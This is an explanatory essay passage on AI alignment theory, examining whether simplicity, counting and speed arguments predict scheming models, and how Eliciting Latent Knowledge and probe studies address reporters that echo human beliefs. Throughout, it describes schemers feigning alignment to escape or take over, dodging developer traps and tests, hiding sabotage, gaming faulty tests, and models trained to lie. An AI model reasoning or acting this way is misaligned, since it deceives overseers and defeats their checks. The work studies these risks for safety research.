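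Training can also find functions that generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. These networks usually lay quite close in weight space to the ones that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random straight line drawn across a circle, from edge to edge, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through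 it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or weight settings that implement each function, not the functions themselves. Far more of these implement a simple function than a complex one. For example, a short program for addition leaves most of a long file free for bits that don't affect the output, while a table of memorised answers fills much more of it. Many more files of that length therefore contain the addition program than the table, so counting files predicts that the network will learn to add.

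This is a good answer about addition, and it agrees with the experiments on random weights. But it makes the counting argument harder to use, because we now need to know whether more weight settings produce schemers than aligned models, and we can't learn that from a long list of possible goals. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". The string "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and if a program stops there, whatever random bits come next will serve as the goal.

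Carlsmith replied that a failed guess in one area doesn't discredit similar guesses elsewhere. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It is sensible to guess that he ate Chinese food. The town also has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, so we might guess that he spent last week going to the cinema. If we learn that he went golfing instead, that should barely change our guess about dinner. Similarly, the success of neural networks shows that training strongly favours some solutions, but this is evidence against schemers only if the same bias also works against them.

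That leaves what Carlsmith calls the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until we learn more about which models training tends to produce. Carlsmith considers this a move towards agnosticism. *Counting arguments in AI safety* accepts that counting can be some evidence, but its author warns in the comments that it can mislead. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet most such animals have legs because evolution doesn't sample sequences at random.

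Belrose and Pope also attack the simplicity argument with a parody. In the parody, simplicity should favour overfitting, because an overfitting network could behave very simply by giving the same answer to every question outside the training set. This fails if we count the whole description, which includes the memorised training answers. Listing 992 of them takes about 14,000 bits, at 14.3 bits each, whereas a program for column addition might take a few thousand.

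They have a better objection to the idea that a model has a separate slot for its goal. Training a whole network for its task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules, and a general-purpose optimiser that could serve any goal would be inefficient. If a "goal" is just our summary of a model's many habits, it can't be a separate term in Hubinger's sum. Hubinger doesn't expect real models to divide so neatly either, but hopes that conclusions from the simple picture will still apply to them.

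Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That seems too confident. One of their reasons is that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But language models already reverse an answer when someone adds the word "not" to a question.

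### How much does a simple goal save?

Carlsmith estimates the schemer's simplicity advantage from the number of parameters needed to represent a concept such as honesty. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them, or 10 billion, to represent concepts of this complexity. If it represents at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would therefore save at most about a millionth of the model's parameters.

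Even this overstates the schemer's advantage in simplicity, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty. It has to know what its designers reward in order to imitate that behaviour. The comparison should count only the extra complexity needed to turn that concept into the model's goal.

Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, as goals a model might have. Wabi-sabi may be harder to represent, but once a model has both concepts, it isn't clear why pursuing wabi-sabi should take more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

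Simplicity might favour a scheming model if models stored their concepts in a numbered list with the simple ones first. If pleasure were number 15 and wabi-sabi number 125,355, their addresses would take about 4 and 17 bits. A schemer could use any suitable goal with a short address near the top of the list, while an aligned model would need the address of the intended goal, however long it was. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best version of the simplicity argument for scheming, but nobody knows whether networks store concepts in anything like this form.

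The saving still seems small. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, 50 bits are enough to give each one a different address, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the intended goal has an address of average length and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

The estimate assumes that the intended goal is a single concept the model already has. If the designers want a particular balance of honesty, helpfulness and caution, the model may need several addresses and a way to weigh those concepts against each other. Hubinger's worry about pointers also applies, because a nearly right concept may be easier to find than the right one.

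### Fifty parameters, or odds of a million billion to one

Fifty parameters are a tiny fraction of a trillion-parameter model. Under a prior of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is description length in bits, a 50-bit advantage multiplies the odds in favour of the simpler model by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Whether the fraction or the change in odds matters depends on how training selects a solution.

If training favours simple solutions because they leave parameters free for other work, then 50 spare parameters help only by lowering the loss. In such a large model, they would lower it so little that random differences between batches of training examples would probably outweigh the effect.

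Alternatively, training may resemble guess-and-check with random weights. If each extra bit in the goal's address halves the share of weight settings that have that goal, a 50-bit difference changes the share by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, which is decisive. The counting argument gives the same figure. If all 2⁵⁰ concepts have 50-bit addresses, and nearly all of them would make a schemer's goal, there are about 10¹⁵ schemers for each aligned model.

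Hubinger describes alignment as some number of bits "underwater", and says the number is unknown. If it were 10, something like training several models and combining them might be enough. Choosing among about a thousand training runs could also make up 10 bits, provided developers could recognise the aligned model. Making up 50 bits this way would take about 10¹⁵ runs.

But the odds of 10¹⁵ apply only if the two models are equally likely in every other respect. If a schemer's extra reasoning fixes another 60 bits in the weights, the odds favour the aligned model by about a thousand to one. Over a million training examples, a performance difference of just 0.00005 bits per example adds up to 50 bits, which would cancel the schemer's 50-bit advantage if it does worse than the aligned model and double it if it does better.

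A 50-bit saving in description also doesn't necessarily make a solution 50 bits more probable under random weights. Musat's grid of weights and Murfet and Troiani's error-tolerant programs both show that a solution with a short description can occupy a small share of weight space. In a network with a trillion weights, the mismatch between description length and share of weight space could easily exceed 50 bits in either direction.

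On Carlsmith's estimate, the goal's simplicity therefore hardly matters if training rewards spare capacity. If training works more like sampling, the goal's simplicity could matter a lot, but we could tell which model is more likely only if we knew the complexity of the rest of the two models to within about 50 bits. Pakman and colleagues' results suggest that gradient descent isn't simply guess-and-check either.

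### Good news for whom?

Belrose and Hubinger disagreed about this in an online exchange. Belrose wrote that a simplicity prior seemed, if anything, like good news for alignment. Hubinger saw almost no hope for networks' inductive biases unless they differed from a true simplicity prior, and cited the argument that the universal prior is malign. Belrose answered that the universal prior wasn't the kind of simplicity prior in question, and that it would be shocking if the networks' bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

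They were partly talking about different things. A schemer answers like an aligned model except when it has a chance to gain power. Lempel-Ziv complexity, which depends on repeated patterns in the answers, would probably be higher for the schemer. But the shortest program that produces the schemer's answers could still be shorter than the aligned model's, if a simple goal and a planner generate both the good behaviour and the exceptions.

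The experiments on small networks give Belrose's view some support, since they found a preference for functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity. They aren't conclusive, because a network with seven inputs has nothing like a planner, and the exceptions in a schemer's behaviour might be too rare to change its measured complexity much.

### What a schemer has to add

A schemer also needs to do reasoning that an aligned model doesn't, which Carlsmith divides into three tasks. The schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal. It has to check whether it is time to escape or take over. If it sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it also has to hide what it has done and keep its excuses consistent.

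The first task may be easy for a capable model, but the second could be hard if developers keep setting traps. Carlsmith compares it to deciding whether to steal in a surveillance state where the police control much of what people see and constantly tempt them into crime. A schemer need not attempt sabotage, but if it never does, it may end up helping its developers make AI safe.

Hubinger counts this reasoning as computation at runtime, but some of it may need its own parameters, just as Sober's egoist needs extra beliefs. A model that already plans well for other purposes might need very few extra parameters. Even so, 50 parameters is such a small saving that a modest circuit for detecting traps could cancel it.

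Carlsmith also compares the benefit of a simpler goal with the extra computation that scheming requires. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and carries out at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If it uses ten of them to work out that it should behave well, it loses about 0.1% of its computation. The simpler goal saves at most a million parameters, on a generous estimate, which is 0.0001% of the total. Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than the simpler goal helps it, although both effects could easily be outweighed by other factors, such as when the developers stop training.

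This comparison also treats simplicity as a matter of capacity. Under Levin's logarithmic penalty for running time, taking 0.1% longer adds only about 0.0014 bits. A 50-bit saving from simplicity would be tens of thousands of times larger. So we can't say whether runtime or simplicity matters more until we know the relative weight training gives them.

Hubinger agrees that a preference for speed would work against schemers but doubts that developers could use one, arguing that it makes models generalise badly. Hubinger cites experiments in which researchers varied the size of a translation model. The smallest models that fitted the training data perfectly were the worst at translating new text, and larger ones did better. But the smallest model has the fewest weights to write down as well as being the fastest to run, so the same results could equally be used against a preference for short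 descriptions.

Carlsmith mentions another possible disadvantage of scheming, without putting much weight on it. A model that does its task only as a means to something else might perform worse than one that cares about the task directly. If two people of similar ability stacked bricks for a million years, one for love of the work and the other for money to spend on paperclips, the first would probably develop better habits and a better eye for bricks.

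### Would a schemer want hydrogen?

The simplicity argument implies that if training strongly favours simple goals and always reaches the simplest solution, a schemer should have the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever it was trained on. Carlsmith imagines that this goal is to maximise hydrogen. Oddly, even a model trained entirely on collecting gold coins would then want to maximise hydrogen.

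Carlsmith is sceptical, and the experiments on goal misgeneralisation give more reason for scepticism. The CoinRun agent and Brown and Young's agents were far too simple to scheme, but their goals clearly came from their experience in training.

Training might make some goals simpler by making their concepts prominent in the model. That would explain a schemer that wants gold coins for ever, but it would also make the designers' goal simpler, since training is full of examples of it. Pretraining may have the same effect. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that because current models learn early what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty", those concepts are more likely to structure their motives. If so, the intended goal might have one of the shorter addresses in the numbered list.

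Hubinger has a separate argument for the case in which the route through training affects the final model. Early on, a model might learn to want gold coins in the current task. Once it understands how training works, a small change that makes it want gold coins for ever also gives it a reason to do whatever its designers reward. Gradient descent could find that change before it built an accurate pointer to the designers' goal. This argument avoids the hydrogen prediction, but it does not rely on the schemer being the simplest final model.

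Strong selection for simplicity would also undermine a schemer's reason to scheme. A model that wants stamps might behave well so that training won't change its goal. But if training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones however the model behaves, behaving well won't protect that goal. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's reply that the model might still behave well on the chance that its goal is already the one training favours. That reason wouldn't apply to a model that could tell its goal wasn't the simplest.

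### Selecting motives by their effects

Hubinger's comparison assumes that all three models do equally well in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Mallen and Shlegeris, drops this assumption. A motive gains influence if it leads to behaviour that makes training strengthen it, and its final probability depends on both this "fitness" and a prior. They describe three kinds of motive that could have the highest fitness:

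- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely tied to being selected.
- Schemers want something that being selected will help them get later, such as paperclips.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives, such as passing tests in code and pleasing the user in conversation, that together earn high reward.

The motive the designers intended usually doesn't earn the most reward, because rewards contain mistakes. Suppose a program has to pass a set of automatic tests and one of them is wrong. A model whose goal is to pass the tests can satisfy the faulty one, while a model whose goal is to write correct code loses reward. If we treat training as Bayesian updating, a few such episodes could outweigh a 50-bit difference in the prior. Mallen and Shlegeris offer the Bayesian comparison only as a rough analogy.

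Simplicity is one of several influences on the prior over an AI's motives. It may favour both fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, because one general motive can take fewer parameters than many special ones. Counting favours schemers over fitness-seekers, but speed favours the reverse and may favour kludges over both. A schemer that never gets a chance to defect might turn into a reward-seeker, because it would be simpler to drop the unused goal and keep seeking reward. The intended motives could also have a high prior if pretraining and the developers' specification make them prominent.

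Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to produce the fittest motive. They think that many current models finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, so the models' behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining.

Developers also select among models by testing them before release. In an "honest test", they credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker accepts and reveals itself. A competent schemer may refuse so that its developers release it. Rejecting the models that fail could therefore leave developers with a higher proportion of aligned models, or of schemers that are good at passing tests.

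*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up by Mallen, adds that an advanced AI's own reflection on what it wants may be the main influence on its motives, and that the behavioral selection model leaves this out. It also predicts that motives will change after release as copies of an AI share memories and influence one another. Neither process has to favour the goal that was simplest in training.

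The few observed cases fit a mixture of motives better than a single very simple goal. Mallen and Shlegeris report that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, schemes only rarely, for animal welfare in some situations and for long-term harmlessness in others. These are human values familiar from its training data, not a simple goal about hydrogen. They also mention an experimental model that is motivated to cheat for reward when it writes code but behaves well in conversation.

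We can't learn from such cases how often training will produce each kind of motive. Baines and colleagues compared two motives in their shipping experiment, but they had chosen and taught both beforehand. *From personas to intentions* says that most existing methods for studying models' characters either describe behaviour on familiar kinds of input or explore without a systematic plan. Even with better methods, a capable schemer would have a reason to act like an aligned model whenever it suspected a test.

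## Does simplicity favour honest reports over reports that a person would believe?

Developers would worry less about schemers if they could ask a model what it expects to happen and trust the answer. But training a model to answer questions, like any other training, doesn't settle how the model will generalise. A model that has learned to say whatever a person would believe can give false answers without having a hidden goal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines whether a preference for simple solutions would prevent this.

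### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imagined AI that operates the machinery of a vault containing a diamond. The vault's owners can watch the room through a camera, but they can't understand most of the plans the AI considers. The AI includes a predictor, a network that takes recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these videos look good because the diamond is safe, and others because the actions would leave a fake on the pedestal or tamper with the camera.

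The predictor presumably represents the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly where people can't tell.

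Two different reporters fit the simple scenes perfectly. The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there. If a system uses the simulator to search for plans with reassuring answers, plans that produce convincing fakes will therefore score well.

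*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that a reporter could also reason in some third way and still get every training answer right.

### Which reporter is shorter?

Training on additional simple scenes can't separate the two reporters, but a difference in their description lengths might. The simulator needs a model of how people understand the world and a method for drawing conclusions from it. The translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor, so it seems shorter. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising complexity, for instance with weight decay. Developers could also train a reporter to answer only one question. The translator would then need rules for only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need most of its model of a person.

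Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's length depends only on the person it simulates, but the translator gets longer the more the predictor's concepts differ from ours. As an invented example, suppose a model of a person takes 10 million bits and the reporter has to translate 1,000 concepts. At 200 bits per concept, the translator takes 200,000 bits, which is far shorter than the simulator. At 20,000 bits per concept, it takes 20 million bits, which is twice as long as the simulator.

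The simulator can be much shorter if the predictor already contains a model of people, as a network trained on human text would. The simulator might then need only 500 bits to locate that model and connect it to the video. That is shorter than even the 200,000-bit translator, though not shorter than a reporter that answers one question using one 200-bit concept.

Two ontologies can be close even if one includes far more things than the other. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor with a separate variable for what is at each point in space. It might have billions of these variables where a person has one idea, "where the diamond is". The translation is still short: go through the points, find the diamond and check whether that point is inside the vault. The extra variables add running time but hardly any description length.

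If the predictor represents only atoms, it has fewer kinds of thing than we do and is more parsimonious in that sense, but the translator has to define "robber" in terms of atoms. A preference for few kinds of thing in the predictor could therefore make an honest reporter longer. The translator is syntactically simple only if our concepts are fairly simple functions of the predictor's variables. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where a network's internal concepts are neither more nor less detailed versions of ours and may have no short explanation.

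### When people get the training answers wrong

If people mislabel some scenes, the simulator also fits the data better, because it copies their mistakes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove two theorems about this for agents that perform optimally under any change in conditions:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the pattern of mistakes is learnable, every such agent simulates the evaluator.
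- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between such agents may still produce the simulator.

Both theorems assume that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so the problem doesn't depend on a mismatch of ontologies. A simplicity prior favours some rules over others, so the second theorem doesn't rule out using one to get an honest reporter. The first theorem is less of a problem for real networks than it sounds, because they may learn a simpler rule even if it makes some errors.

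The formula for the switching point between two rules gives an estimate of how long that might last. Suppose the translator is 10,000 bits shorter than the simulator and people systematically mislabel 1% of the scenes. If each mislabelled scene again adds about 6.6 bits to the translator's total description, the simulator's total becomes shorter after about 150,000 scenes. In this case, more data makes an honest reporter less likely.

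Random errors don't have this effect, since no short rule predicts them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* makes the same distinction. When a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, it avoids some but not all of the weaker model's errors. Systematic errors, such as rewarding flattery, are harder to avoid because learning a simple bad rule then reduces the loss a lot.

### Other penalties, and how a bad reporter could avoid them

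Christiano and colleagues next consider penalising computation time. To answer even one question, the simulator has to infer what a person would make of the whole video. The translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred, but if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to check many of them. If the human inferences are easy, the simulator's work doesn't grow with the predictor's size, so the simulator could be faster.

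A time penalty would favour the translator only if the training scenes were hard enough that reusing the predictor's work was the best way to save time. Extremely hard problems, such as decoding an encrypted message, might not help because the predictor can't solve them either. Christiano and colleagues still think this proposal is much more promising than their earlier ones.

They also suggest penalising dependence on variables that the predictor computes late. The predicted video comes last, so the simulator apparently has to wait for it, while the translator can read off the diamond's location earlier. The counterexample is a thief who first makes the camera show a safe diamond permanently, and then steals the real one only if nobody will notice. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still undecided.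 A reporter can therefore finish before the honest one by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so.

Another penalty would apply to reporters that work with many different predictors. The translator relies on the details of one predictor and would produce gibberish with another, while the simulator needs only the video. However, a simulator could avoid the penalty by carrying a description of the right predictor and producing gibberish with any other. This adds little complexity if the predictor is short to describe, as a model of low-level physics might be. The translator for such a predictor can still be long and slow, because the predictor's ontology is huge.

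Developers could also compare answers across scenes. If tampering is visible in one scene but not in an almost identical one, a reporter that mentions it only in the first looks suspicious. To pass this check, a bad reporter would have to give consistent answers across scenes, which takes more computation. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this could still take less computation than translating a sufficiently complicated predictor.

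Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, later invited other proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 and paid out $274,000. One proposal considers a series of cases in which a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, faster each time. At some speed the camera no longer records the movement, and the simulator's answer suddenly changes even though almost nothing in the room is different from the case before. Penalising such jumps should favour the translator. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding "not" to a sentence changes the predictor's activity only slightly while greatly changing the situation described, so the translator's answers jump too.

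Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI work out the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could encode that information in its answers to questions that people can't check.

The number of counterexamples makes the case against these penalties look stronger than it is, because Christiano and colleagues reject a penalty if it fails for any predictor they can imagine, however unlikely. They want a method that would work in the worst case, and Christiano gave about a 50% chance that one exists.

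### Do good learners end up with our concepts?

Training would be much more likely to produce the translator if capable networks tended to develop concepts like ours. The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that the world has summaries useful to many different minds, so humans and AI systems should both find them.

The mathematical version concerns latent variables, the ones an agent has to infer. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* derives two conditions for a latent variable to be natural:

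- Mediation: once we know the variable, the observations give no further information about one another.
- Redundancy: we can recover the variable even if we leave out any one of the observations.

If five cameras point at the pedestal, the diamond's position roughly meets both conditions. It explains why the pictures agree, and any four cameras are enough to find it. *Natural Latents* (2025) proves that under these conditions an agent can guarantee that its latent variable is a function of another agent's latent variables. The result holds approximately if the conditions hold only approximately.

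This would guarantee that a translation exists, but not that it is short. The theorem also assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about what they observe, but we would want to question the predictor because it predicts things we can't. Tampering can also destroy the redundancy. If a thief makes all five cameras show the same fake image, then that fake image is the variable that explains their agreement and can be recovered from any four of them. Finding the real diamond would require another observation, such as the weight on the pedestal. *natural latents the math* adds that nobody knows which environments and agents produce many natural latents.

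The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a more empirical version of the same hope. It holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even across text and images, because they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. To test this, researchers can give two networks matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions. For a given item, they list the ten others that each network represents as most similar to it. If six appear on both lists, the overlap is 60%.

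*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that part of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Using larger models and combining scores from many layers can both inflate the measured similarity (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026). When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how much similarity arises with shuffled inputs, the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared. Larger networks still agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not about the distances between them.

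In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction itself can remove the growth, because it adjusts the highest score found across many layers. They consider overall convergence an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On a standard measure of similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training made them less alike. The remaining similarity was mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model selects an answer. These results suggest that shared architecture accounts for some of the resemblance, but they don't refute the hypothesis, which is about better models compared with worse ones.

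Convergence also would not show that networks have found the one correct description of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to that inference, and *an ontology of representations limits of universality* argues that current systems are converging on the human-scale world as our instruments and theories present it. This could shorten an honest reporter, since concepts learned from human data should be easier to translate. But a network also learns from the same data what people believe and how they go wrong, so convergence on human concepts could also shorten a reporter that says what a person would believe.

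### What do probes and fine-tuned models report?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity, so it is a very simple reporter. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested probes on a game in which a language model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1. Training rewarded the model for telling an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn to detect either.

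Jayabahu scored the probes by how often they ranked a random case where the bit was 1 above a random case where it was 0, so guessing would score 0.5. For a version of Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals, probes trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means they ranked almost every pair backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. So the model still represented the true bit, and the first probes had detected something closer to the answer the model was supposed to give.

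The results varied between probes. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B instructed to deceive rivals, two probes were both perfect on new conversations with allies, but one scored 0.080 with rivals and the other 0.986. This is a small example of the reporter problem, and an easy one because the secret bit appeared in the prompt, so there was no gap between ontologies. The successful Gemma probes also had about twice as many training examples, including correct labels for conversations with rivals. The vault's owners have no such labels for the scenes that matter most.

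In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that don't need those labels. Some train a probe on easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger. Others use no labels and look for true-or-false answers that fit together. The researchers took maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead added punctuation to one of the solutions at random, accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points.

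Canavan and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B whether political statements were factually correct. For all but one family of methods, the answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. They suggest that the methods find whichever feature is most salient to the model. This is plausible, but they infer that political leaning is salient from these same results. Without a separate measure of salience, "salient" may mean only "what the method found", which is similar to the problem with trivial simplicity.

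*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a cleaner example. The researchers secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Their method, which had no labels, did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected good poetry with the sun.

Even probes trained on labelled facts can be poor at detecting flattery. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B science questions, then asked again after a supposed expert had endorsed a different answer, and collected the cases where the model switched to the expert's answer. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about the world, worked well on other kinds but scored only about 0.55 at detecting these switches. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so a general signal of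 truth was available that the narrower probes had missed.

The later training that turns a language model into a chat assistant seems to make this worse. In a related comparison, probes trained on several kinds of truth scored 0.74 on flattering answers before that training and 0.62 after it.

All these probes learn from labels that people supply. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that such labels record what people know, which may differ from what the model represents. We can check on a map that Bissau isn't in Congo, but we can't learn from the map how the model classifies the claim that it is.

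Some evidence is more favourable to the translator. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually recovered what the model knew, regardless of its output. These models had learned the facts before they learned to misreport them, so a translation may have been easy to find.

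*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests a way to get honest answers from the model itself. Harris, Corra and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge users' answers to one-digit sums, with rewards that often favoured agreeing with the user. Each training prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they told the model that its evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, a description it had never seen. It then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to use the description, but in the other three it remained sycophantic.
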